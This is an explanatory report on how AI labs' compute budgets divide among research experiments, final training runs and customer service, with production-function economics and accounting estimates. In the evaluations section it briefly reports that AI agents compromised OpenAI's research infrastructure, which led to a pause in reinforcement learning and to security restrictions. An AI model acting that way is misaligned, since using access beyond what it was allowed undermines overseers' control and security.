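# Separating research compute from final training runs and customer service in AI lab budgets

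## What a lab's compute spending pays for

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large AI models and sell access to them. Both activities require specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the two companies rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The use of these chips is usually called "compute" and can be measured in hours of chip time, arithmetic operations or dollars. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which took the figure from the company's stock-market prospectus.

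A lab's compute spending covers three uses. Researchers use experiment compute to find out how to build better models. Final training runs produce the models the lab releases, and serving compute runs those models for paying and free users. Experiments and final training runs together make up research and development (R&D) compute. People who study the pace of AI research mostly need the figure for experiments alone, which labs seldom publish.

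### A year of chip use

Suppose a lab plans to release a new model at the end of the year. In the first months, its researchers train many small models, each to test an idea, such as a different mixture of training text or a change to the network's design. Most ideas fail, and training a small model is a cheap way to find that out. Researchers then test the successful ideas in derisking runs, which are smaller or partial versions of the planned training run. A change that helps a small model sometimes does nothing for a large one, so the lab checks before committing its biggest cluster of chips for months.

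Other chips run the lab's existing models to produce training examples, known as synthetic data. The lab may also train whole models that it never releases. All of this comes before the final training run, which has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large amount of data. In post-training, the lab shapes the model's behavior with further examples and with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count both stages as part of the final run.

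After a lab releases a model, it uses chips to answer users' requests. This cost continues as long as the lab offers the model, and it rises with use. Running a trained model is called inference. It is called internal inference when the lab's own staff use the models, for example to write code, run research agents or test new versions. A chip does much the same work for an employee as for a customer, but the employee's request may help build the next model.

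Real labs do research, final training runs and customer service at the same time. While the public uses one model, a lab is training its successor and researchers are trying out ideas for the model after that.

The final run gets most of the public attention because it produces the named model, but it is a poor guide to the cost of development. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at all three labs they examined: OpenAI (about $500 million of $5 billion in 2024) and the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5 did, but Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

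### Why the public figure mixes the three

A lab's spending on research compute is hard to separate from its other compute spending partly because the lab buys chip time in bulk and then decides what to run on it. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns its workloads to different types of chips at different cloud providers. A bill from one provider may therefore cover both customer requests and research.

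A second difficulty is that the accounting categories are unclear. Reports on OpenAI's finances in 2024 gave separate amounts for "training", "research" and "inference", but nobody outside the company knows where it drew the line between training and research. A derisking run, for example, could be counted as either. Epoch AI therefore combined the two into a single R&D figure.

Outside estimates usually start from physical capacity, which doesn't show how the compute is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) draws on electrical power, financial filings and studies of data centers. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million. Both numbers cover research, training and inference together.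 For OpenAI, reported figures also suggest that compute was split about equally between R&D and inference in 2025, and that R&D had the larger share in 2024.

Growth in a lab's total compute spending doesn't show how much its research compute grew. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on "compute and infrastructure" at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's sales also grew very fast over those years, so the increase could come from running far more experiments or mostly from serving far more customers.

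In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs publicly measure three things, one of which was how they allocate compute. Part of its argument, quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, was that compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research for an outsider to verify.

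### Researchers, experiments and the elasticity of substitution

Experiment compute is worth measuring separately because it bears on what holds AI research back. Software progress comes from trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers supply the ideas and the code, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and how compute is useless without researchers to supply experiments worth running. An input "binds" when adding more of the other input yields little. Compute binds, for example, if a lab doubles its research staff and progress barely quickens because everyone is waiting for chips.

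That account excludes serving compute, because answering customers' questions doesn't test research ideas. Final training runs do matter for progress, because they raise a model's abilities through sheer scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates this training compute from experimental compute, which may be a strong complement to research labor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists experimental, inference and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labor and data.

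Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The usual choice here is the constant-elasticity form:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Y is research output, or the pace of software progress. K is experiment compute, and L is research labor, human or artificial. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. ρ sets how well one input can substitute for the other, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures the same thing on a more convenient scale. If chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its chips per researcher by about 5% when σ is 0.5 and about 20% when σ is 2.

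When σ is near 0, the inputs work in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks, and the scarcer one limits output. At any value below 1 they are complements, so with compute fixed, extra labor raises output only up to a ceiling. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas form. Each 1% increase in labor then raises output by the same percentage, which is less than 1%, however much labor the lab already has, so there is no ceiling. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and a lab could in principle make progress with one of them almost alone.

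When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows and output approaches a ceiling of Y = a^(1/ρ) × K. The table holds compute at 1, sets a at 0.5 and starts from an output of 1.

| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | very negative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | about 6 |
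| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

With ten times the labor, the rows for σ from 0.71 to 1 have similar values. They differ substantially only after labor has grown enormously, so σ is hard to estimate from a lab's experience so far, even though it is very important for what happens later.

The weight a has its own measurement problem. In the Cobb-Douglas case, a firm that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to its exponent, so one can infer the exponents from the firm's budget. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this for research in general, setting the exponent on cognitive labor to 0.7 because labor accounts for around 70% of R&D spending in US data. If an AI lab's compute line includes the cost of serving customers, the same method makes research look more dependent on chips than it is.

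### Why forecasts of automated research depend on σ

AI systems already do part of the research at leading labs, and their share is growing. If they come to do most of it, L can rise very quickly, since a lab can run many copies of a model and each improvement to the model makes every copy more useful. K can't grow this way. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, outpacing the growth in the world's supply, but this was possible because it started with a small share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Once the top labs hold a much larger share, growth in their compute will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers make chips.

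So automation would move labs toward the right-hand side of the table, with far more labor per unit of experiment compute than anyone has observed. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a possible future in which AI systems are fully self-improving and only compute limits how fast they improve. How tight that limit would be depends on σ.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines this dispute. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. Skeptics use estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, which would cap software progress at about six times today's speed if compute were fixed. Forethought doubts that this estimate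 applies to AI research. In manufacturing studies, the ratio of labor to capital typically changes by a factof about two, while the forecast involves a change of many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, whereas AI would make workers smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

Forethought also objects to measuring K in chips, because researchers need experiments and chips are only the means to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so K grows even if the number of chips is fixed. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that a lab can run only a limited number of those. Forethought replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, as training runs grew faster than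 the world's supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a fair point against the strictest version of the skeptic's claim, but it doesn't settle how far a lab can keep shrinking its experiments before they stop predicting what happens at full size.

The choice of research model matters a good deal. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that compute and labor were strong substitutes under one model, but that their elasticity of substitution (σ) was near 0 under another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

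In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Tadepalli gives METR's figure for AI's share as 80% but argues that the true share is below half, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute to match, and the extra compute deserves some of the credit. In his Cobb-Douglas formula, which has exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, ten times the labor gives about 3.5 times the progress if compute is unchanged and ten times the progress if compute also grows tenfold. Reliable data on Anthropic's experiment compute over time would do much to settle the disagreement.

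### Chip-hours, FLOP, utilization and amortization

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Epoch AI's low figures for GPT-4.5's final training run are 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 86 million chip-hours. Multiplying chip-hours by a rental price, typically around $2 per hour for an H100, gives the cost in dollars.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Analysts measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. The Nvidia H800, a version of the H100, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

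No real workload reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Utilization, or MFU, is the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves. With utilization of 25%, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million H800-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per hour. The general conversion, which Denain and Wu use, is:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

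Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP because utilization varies. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, since jobs fail, researchers stop to find bugs and chips sit idle between runs. If experiments take 90% of R&D spending at 15% utilization, and final runs take the other 10% at 30%, final runs perform about 18% of the FLOP. Either percentage is valid, but a calculation that mixes the two measures will be wrong.

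Amortization spreads a cost over several years in a company's accounts. A company that incurs $2 billion in research compute costs in one year and amortizes them over two may report only $1 billion for that year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period when it adjusted OpenAI's reported research compute for 2024, though the reports described the period only as "multiple years". A longer period would mean that the same reported figure represented a larger total cost.

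### From the total to experiment compute

Since labs rarely report experiment compute, the usual way to estimate it is by subtraction:

Experiment compute = total compute − serving compute − final training runs

Dividing the result by total compute gives the experiment share, s. The work goes in this order:

1. Set the boundaries. Choose a period and a unit, and decide where the awkward workloads belong. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log R&D, external inference, internal inference and monitoring separately in GPU-hours, and estimate idle chips as well. Several of these fit none of the three uses neatly.
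2. Find the total for that period, and undo any amortization so that it reflects the compute that the lab actually used.
3. Remove serving compute, taking care to leave in the inference that the lab runs for its own research.
4. Remove the final training runs of released models, after converting their FLOP into the unit of the total.
5. Check the remainder against direct records of compute use, where a lab has published any. A remainder absorbs every error in the earlier steps, so it needs a test from outside the calculation.
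6. Use the result as K in the production function. If a lab spends $10 billion on compute, of which $5 billion goes to serving and $1 billion to final runs, then experiments take $4 billion and s is 0.4. An analyst who put the whole $10 billion into the formula would overstate K by a factor of 2.5.

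## Deciding what counts as experiment compute

Estimating experiment compute starts with deciding what to count, and that choice can change the answer more than any of the arithmetic that follows. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, put "research experiments" at 4% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year imply about 66%, because subtracting $1.8 billion for inference and $500 million for final training runs from the $6.8 billion total leaves $4.5 billion.

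Both estimates give most of the compute to R&D, but they define experiments differently. Dean lists synthetic data (20%), research automation (1%) and training runs (40%) separately, and his training runs include attempts to scale up to the next generation of models. Epoch AI excludes only the final runs of models that OpenAI released, about 7% of the total. Dean calls his split a best guess, and some of the gap between the estimates comes from different guesses about how large the runs were.

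Either boundary can be right, depending on what is being estimated. An estimate of what a model cost to build should cover everything that went into it, including failed attempts, because the lab paid for those too, while an estimate of a research production function should count only the compute that tests ideas. Many uses of chips belong in only one of these totals.

### Derisking runs, abandoned models and failed runs

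Derisking runs are fairly easy to classify. Epoch AI excludes them from the cost of final runs, which makes them experiments. They test choices, and a bad result can change the plan. Finding out whether a method works at scale is a large part of AI research, so a production function should probably count them as experiments too, even if a lab makes them only because it is planning a particular model and some merely check whether the software works on thousands of chips. The classification doesn't affect the total in a cost estimate, which includes derisking runs either way.

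A run's status can also change after it starts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two parallel runs on 512 GPUs each between pre-training and post-training. The developers merged the resulting models, so both runs went into the product. They ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. After releasing the model, they continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 chip-hours, to produce Olmo 3.1. That run began as one of several trials, so nobody could have labeled it correctly until it ended.

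If experiment compute is whatever remains of R&D compute after subtracting final training runs, it includes large models that a lab trains but never releases. Denain and Wu count them that way. A good argument for this is that a lab can learn things from a disappointing large model that it could not learn from small runs. But one such model can distort the total. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs, including $1 billion on a model it meant to sell and then dropped. Using the full $4 billion would overstate the lab's spending on ordinary experiments by a third. For a production function, it is more consistent to treat an abandoned run like a final run of the same size, since deciding not to sell the model doesn't change what the lab learned from training it.

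Some unreleased models are only awaiting release, so the problem is one of timing. Others go to particular customers without a public release, and for cost purposes these are products. Denain and Wu leave them out of their final-run totals, reasoning that the labs probably released their largest models or built the private ones with a little extra training on the same base.

Whether a failed run counts as experiment compute depends on why it failed. If training breaks down because a new method is unstable, the lab has learned something about the method. If a machine breaks and the lab restarts from the last saved copy, the lost hours belong to the job that was interrupted. The final reinforcement-learning runs for Olmo 3's largest reasoning model took about five days, and the developers lost at least one of those days to stability problems. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and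 Strubell, 2026) measures the chip-hours and energy behind Olmo 3. It counts failed runs as development, together with searches for good settings and ablations, which are experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed. That suits the paper's aim of measuring the whole project's environmental impact.

An outside analyst usually has no such log. Estimates based on FLOP include only the computation that went into the released model, so hours lost to restarts are left in the remainder and counted as experiments, unless the analyst assumes a utilization low enough to cover them.

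### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

An estimate of a model's cost should include the text a lab generates to train it, just as it would include purchased data. The argument for counting the compute used to generate that text as experiment compute is that researchers try many data recipes before choosing one, and the same data can go into several models. Denain and Wu count it among the R&D costs outside the final training run.

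Experiments took 84% of the Olmo 3 project's energy if generating synthetic data counts as experimentation, and 68% if it counts as production. Morrison and colleagues list data generation separately, at 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different kind of chip from the one used for training. The chip-hours are not comparable, but the emissions figures imply that data generation used about 2.0 gigawatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than all the final runs together. A production function should include only the trial batches, because generating data in bulk from a settled recipe doesn't test anything.

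Reinforcement learning after pre-training belongs to the final run when it shapes the released model, but most of it doesn't. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, and between 91% and 93% of that was development work, such as trying out different reward designs. The development share for pre-training was lower, at 68.5%. If another lab's split were similar, an analyst who assigned all its reinforcement learning compute to the final run would overstate that part of the final run more than tenfold.

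Reinforcement learning can also look like customer service, because the model has to write answers through ordinary inference before the lab can score them. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, writing answers took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to that version. If a lab's records sort jobs only into training and inference, much of this work may be recorded as inference, and an analyst could mistakenly remove it along with serving compute.

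### Evaluations, free users and idle chips

Evaluation compute belongs with the activity it supports. Scoring fifty small models to see which training mixture did best is part of an experiment. Testing a finished model before release is part of the cost of that model, and checking live conversations for misuse is part of serving. Tests before release often use too little compute to noticeably change the total. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement, mentions about 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red teaming, in which software looks for ways around a model's safeguards. Those hours are measured in A100s, older Nvidia chips with about a third of an H100's peak speed, so the work would cost less than half a million dollars at $2 per H100-hour.

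Safety research can use much more compute. In July 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of AI use inside the company, reports that tests of safety and security improvements made up most of the reinforcement-learning experiments on the company's Astra models between July 20 and August 6, measured by GPU allocation. If Y in the production function stands for progress in capabilities, K should exclude these experiments because they were inputs to safety and security instead.

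Compute used to answer free users is serving compute, however the company classifies it in its accounts. This holds even when a lab tests an idea by giving different users different versions of a model, because it would have had to answer those users anyway.

Reserved but idle chips cost money but perform no operations, so they count toward a total measured in dollars but not one measured in FLOP. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of the time waiting for other chips to finish generating answers. A budget should assign that time to the job that reserved the chips. For the same reason, chips that a lab keeps free so that researchers needn't queue belong in the research budget. A production function, though, should count only the experiments that are run. If a lab cuts the idle share of its research chips from 40% to 20%, it can run a third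 more experiments without renting more chips, and a measure based on spending won't reflect the increase.

### What a final run teaches

Final training runs produce knowledge as well as models. Small experiments forecast how a design will behave at full size, and only the full run can check that forecast. Engineers also learn which parts of the system fail during weeks of continuous use, and researchers find out where the model is still weak, which helps them choose the next experiments. If research input means compute that teaches the lab something, subtracting the whole final run understates it.

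The main reason to exclude a final training run from experiment compute is that researchers learn little about individual ideas from it. The run combines many choices without varying any of them, so researchers can't tell which ones caused a good result. The lab also tries hard to remove surprises beforehand, and the better it does this, the less it can learn from the run. The lab would pay for the run even if it expected to learn nothing, because it needs the product.

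This will not convince skeptics who trust only experiments close to full size, because they consider the final run the most valuable experiment of the year.

Economists call this a problem of joint products. A sheep farmer who sells both wool and meat can't say how much of the feed went into each, and no accounting rule settles it. An analyst can still give the final run a partial weight:

K = E + λF

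Research compute can be written as E + λF, where E is experiment compute, F is the compute for final runs, and λ is the fraction of a final run that the analyst treats as research. Setting λ to 0 excludes final runs, as in the ordinary subtraction, and setting it to 1 counts them in full. An analyst can choose λ by estimating how much compute, as a fraction of the final run, the lab would have used to get the same information if it hadn't needed the product. If the lab could have stopped after a fifth of the run and learned nearly as much, λ is about 0.2. Someone who believes that small experiments are nearly worthless could argue for a value above 1.

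The choice of λ usually has a modest effect on K. For OpenAI in 2024, when final runs took about a tenth of R&D compute spending, counting them in full raises K by 11%. For MiniMax, where Denain and Wu put the share at 22.6%, the increase is 29%.

λ also doesn't affect the estimate of σ if final runs keep the same share of R&D compute over time, because multiplying every value of K by the same number changes the weight a in the production function but not σ. A changing share can distort the estimate. Suppose a lab's R&D compute rises from $2 billion to $10 billion while the share of final runs falls from a half to a fifth. Experiment compute then grows eightfold, from $1 billion to $8 billion, while total R&D compute grows only fivefold. A shift of this size is plausible. Morrison and colleagues found that development took 82% of GPU-hours for Olmo 3, compared with about 50% for an earlier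 set of models with fewer training stages.

A final run also helps later research by producing a better AI model, which can then write code and run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* represents this effect separately, with training compute raising AI capabilities and those capabilities speeding up the search for better algorithms. An analyst using an economic model of this kind should let λ cover only the information from the run, to avoid counting the better model's benefit twice.

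There is little evidence about λ, so it is practical to do the calculation twice, once without final runs and once counting them in full. If both results support the same conclusion about what limits research, there is no need to settle the value of λ.

### Chips with more than one use

A lab can serve customers by day and run research on the same chips at night, when demand is lower. Suppose it rents 100,000 chips. Customers need 80,000 of them for twelve hours a day and 30,000 for the other twelve, and research takes the rest. Serving then uses 55% of the chip-hours and research 45%. But the lab had to rent 80,000 chips to meet peak demand, so one could reasonably assign 80% of the bill to customer service and treat much of the night-time research as nearly free.

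For a production function, chip-hours are the better measure, because an experiment yields the same result regardless of whose needs justified renting the chip. But chip-hours may overstate what the lab can do. Chips that must go back to serving customers every morning are suitable for small jobs that can stop and restart, but much less suitable for a large run that needs thousands of chips for weeks.

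When experiments share chips with other work, the average allocation can also differ from the marginal one. The average allocation is s, the share of all chip-hours that goes to experiments. The marginal allocation is the share of an added chip-hour that would go to experiments, or the share of a lost one that would come out of them. A lab with s at 0.4 might put nearly all of an extra shipment of chips into experiments if it already has enough to serve its customers, or none if a popular new product has left customers waiting.

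In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI found that over the following week, the GPUs allocated to those models in the reinforcement-learning work it analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra models had held about a quarter of the GPUs. Subtracting the lost Astra time from the total would therefore give a fall of about 15% in reinforcement-learning compute, but the actual fall was about 2%. The episode lasted a week and involved moves between research uses only, so it doesn't show how a lab shifts compute between research and customer service.

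Measuring K for a past year requires the average allocation, but predicting how a new data center or a legal limit on some kinds of training would affect research requires the marginal allocation, which a yearly total can't show.

### Internal inference for staff and research agents

AI use by a lab's own researchers was once too small to matter for these estimates. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. Emberson reached the estimate in the title of *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* by valuing researchers' use at the prices outside customers pay. At $2 an hour, $2,400 would rent 50 H100s around the clock. The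 compute actually used is probably less, since list prices normally include a profit margin.

These figures don't show what share of research compute goes to internal inference. In July, OpenAI reported that the share used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no data on how much of any lab's R&D spending goes to inference. Some internal inference isn't research. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now generates more than 85% of their output tokens (the units in which models write text) with Codex, its coding agent. Experiment compute should exclude this use because it is an office expense.

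Research agents make experiment compute hard to define because they use compute to do the work of labor. When an agent writes the code for an experiment that trains a small model, the chips running the agent replace a researcher's time, while the chips training the model carry out the experiment. In the production function, the agent therefore belongs in L and the small model in K. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* similarly treats the compute that runs AI researchers as a substitute for human ones, and leaves experimental compute out of its model. In practice the two uses are hard to separate, because both can draw on the same pool of chips, and one agent may train a model, read the result and start the next run within an hour. Someone estimating a model's cost can include both without distinguishing them, but someone estimating σ has to separate them, because putting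 agents in K makes extra labor look like extra compute, and putting them in both K and L counts them twice.

### Three definitions

The middle definition in the table matches the usual calculation, R&D compute minus final training runs, and is normally the only one an outsider can estimate from public figures. The narrow definition also excludes several items for which labs publish little data. All three definitions exclude compute used to serve customers, including free users, and compute used when office staff work with AI.

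| Definition | What it includes | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Small experiments, derisking runs, trial batches of synthetic data, trial runs of reinforcement learning, and evaluations that score experiments | How much do researchers and experiments each limit research output? |
| Middle | Everything in the narrow definition, plus abandoned and unreleased large models, bulk synthetic data, safety testing before release, research agents, and idle chips reserved for research | How does a lab divide its R&D compute between exploration and the final runs of released models? |
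| Broad | Everything in the middle definition, plus the final training runs of released models | What did it cost to develop a model or a generation of models? |

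## Removing the cost of serving customers

If a company's accounts list compute for research and training separately from serving, an analyst can read off its R&D compute. If they give only a total, the analyst has to estimate serving compute and subtract it, which is riskier because a small error in the estimate can become a large error in the result. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on compute, including $7 billion on serving. An analyst who estimates serving at $8 billion is only 14% too high, but gets $2 billion for R&D compute instead of $3 billion, which is a third too low.

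### Where serving and research appear in the accounts

Most companies report a "cost of revenue" or "cost of sales", which is what they spend to supply paying customers. At an AI lab this is mainly serving compute, though it may also include customer support, hosting and fees to sales partners. The R&D line includes R&D compute, researchers' pay and purchased data. A lab may also record some serving compute under sales and marketing because it regards serving free users as a form of advertising.

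Audited annual accounts are the most reliable source, because an outside firm has checked them. The next most reliable is the prospectus a company publishes before it sells shares on a stock exchange. It usually contains audited accounts for past years, and its notes may break down the largest costs, but the figures for the latest months often haven't had a full audit. Other documents written for investors are less reliable, since they often contain forecasts and the company can define the categories as it likes. When any of these documents leak, outsiders may see the numbers without the explanatory notes.

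The official figures for Anthropic in 2026 are the hardest in the table to divide, although they are more reliable than the investor figures for OpenAI in 2024, which do separate serving from R&D.

| Company and period | Source | Where serving compute appears | Where R&D compute appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Prospectus | Separate figure | Separate figure |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Prospectus | Separate figure | Separate figure |
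| OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | Leaked audited accounts | Cost of revenue, and probably sales and marketing | R&D, along with pay and data |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Leaked investor documents | "Inference" | "Training" and "research" |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Press reports of company projections | No figure; analysts infer it from a margin | Spending on training models |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Prospectus | "Compute and infrastructure" | The same line |

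### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are the easiest cases because the prospectuses for their January 2026 public share sales contain enough detail to identify each kind of compute. Epoch AI used them to estimate that MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and that Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of that year. R&D therefore accounted for 79% of compute spending at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai.

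These shares are a poor guide to larger labs. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in those nine months and Z.ai had $27 million in its six, so neither had many customers to serve compared with OpenAI or Anthropic. The shares may also be out of date. *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*, a summary of MiniMax's results for the first half of 2026 by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, gives cost of sales of $95.8 million, up 258% from a year earlier, and R&D expenses of $297 million, up 139%. Serving has therefore probably taken a growing share of MiniMax's compute. However, the new R&D figure can't replace the $142 million, because it includes researchers' pay.

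### OpenAI's audited accounts

In June 2026, Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times independently verified them. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Quartz (2026). The accounts list what OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud provider, under each heading.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
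|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.5 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

The $19.18 billion for R&D is much too large to use as a figure for R&D compute, because it includes the pay of very highly paid engineers. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated the components in *Can AI companies become profitable?* a few months before the leak. Their total for 2025 was about $15 billion, made up of $8.3 billion for AI compute, $4.6 billion for staff, $1 billion for data, $600 million for other computing costs such as networking, and $400 million for offices and administration.

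The audited figure is about $4 billion higher. If all the difference were compute, R&D compute would be about $12.5 billion instead of $8.3 billion. But the staff estimate is also uncertain, because Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 60% of all pay went to R&D, the same share they assumed for compute.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft narrow the estimate a little. capefearadvisors calculates in *OpenAI, adding it up* that 55% of the R&D line went to Microsoft, compared with 81% of cost of revenue. Zitron believes the $10.59 billion R&D payment was most likely for training models. If so, R&D compute was well above $8.3 billion, even before counting anything OpenAI rented from other providers. But the payment could also include inference, and another leak suggests that it does.

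Several months earlier, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* had reported that OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference on Microsoft's cloud between January and September 2025. Yet OpenAI's payments to Microsoft outside R&D were only $6.6 billion for the whole year. If both leaks are accurate and cover the same costs, OpenAI recorded at least $2 billion of inference as R&D. If inference spending in the fourth quarter matched the third, the full-year total would have been $12.3 billion, and OpenAI would have recorded $5.7 billion of it as R&D, more than half of its R&D payment to Microsoft.

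Some inference belongs in the R&D line, such as generating synthetic data or running research agents. If the inference counted there also included ordinary users' requests, the line would overstate R&D compute. The inference figures are weaker evidence than the accounts, because the Financial Times verified only the accounts and because the inference figures conflict with other reports. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts them at $8.4 billion for that year. Together, these reports would imply about $2.1 billion for 2024, but Zitron's figure for that year is $3.76 billion.

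### OpenAI's 2024 investor documents and the amortization period

Epoch AI's widely used split for 2024 uses older and weaker evidence than the audited accounts provide. It comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were still forecasts. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for amortized research compute.

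The R&D total depends on the amortization period, which Epoch AI assumed to be two years. If OpenAI spread its 2024 research cost evenly over n years, and the $1 billion was the first year's charge, the full cost was n × $1 billion. The table shows the effect of changing n.

| Years of amortization | Research compute used in 2024 | R&D compute | Total with inference | R&D share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
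| 1 | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5.8 billion | 69% |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | $6.8 billion | 74% |
| 3 | $3 billion | $6 billion | $7.8 billion | 77% |

Between the first row and the last, the R&D share changes by only eight percentage points, but the dollar amount rises by half. The choice of row therefore has little effect on estimates of how OpenAI divided its compute, but a large effect on estimates of how much its research compute grew between 2024 and 2025. Given R&D compute of $8.3 billion in 2025, growth would be 2.1-fold using the first row and 1.4-fold using the last.

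The table also assumes that none of the $1 billion came from spending in earlier years. If OpenAI was already amortizing research compute from 2023, part of the charge was for that year's experiments. Suppose the amortization period was two years and spending on research compute quadrupled from 2023 to 2024. Then $1 billion is half of the 2024 cost, C, plus half of the 2023 cost, C/4, which makes C $1.6 billion and the R&D total $4.6 billion. If the period was three years and spending quadrupled each year, C is about $2.3 billion and the total is $5.3 billion. Including earlier spending therefore lowers the totals for the longer periods, bringing them closer to the middle of the table.

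OpenAI's audited accounts don't show which of the three totals is right, because all three fit within its 2024 R&D expenses of $7.81 billion. A total of $6 billion would leave $1.8 billion for researchers' pay, stock awards and data, which seems low but isn't impossible.

All three totals may be slightly too high for a different reason. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's $3 billion for training also covered other expenses, such as data.

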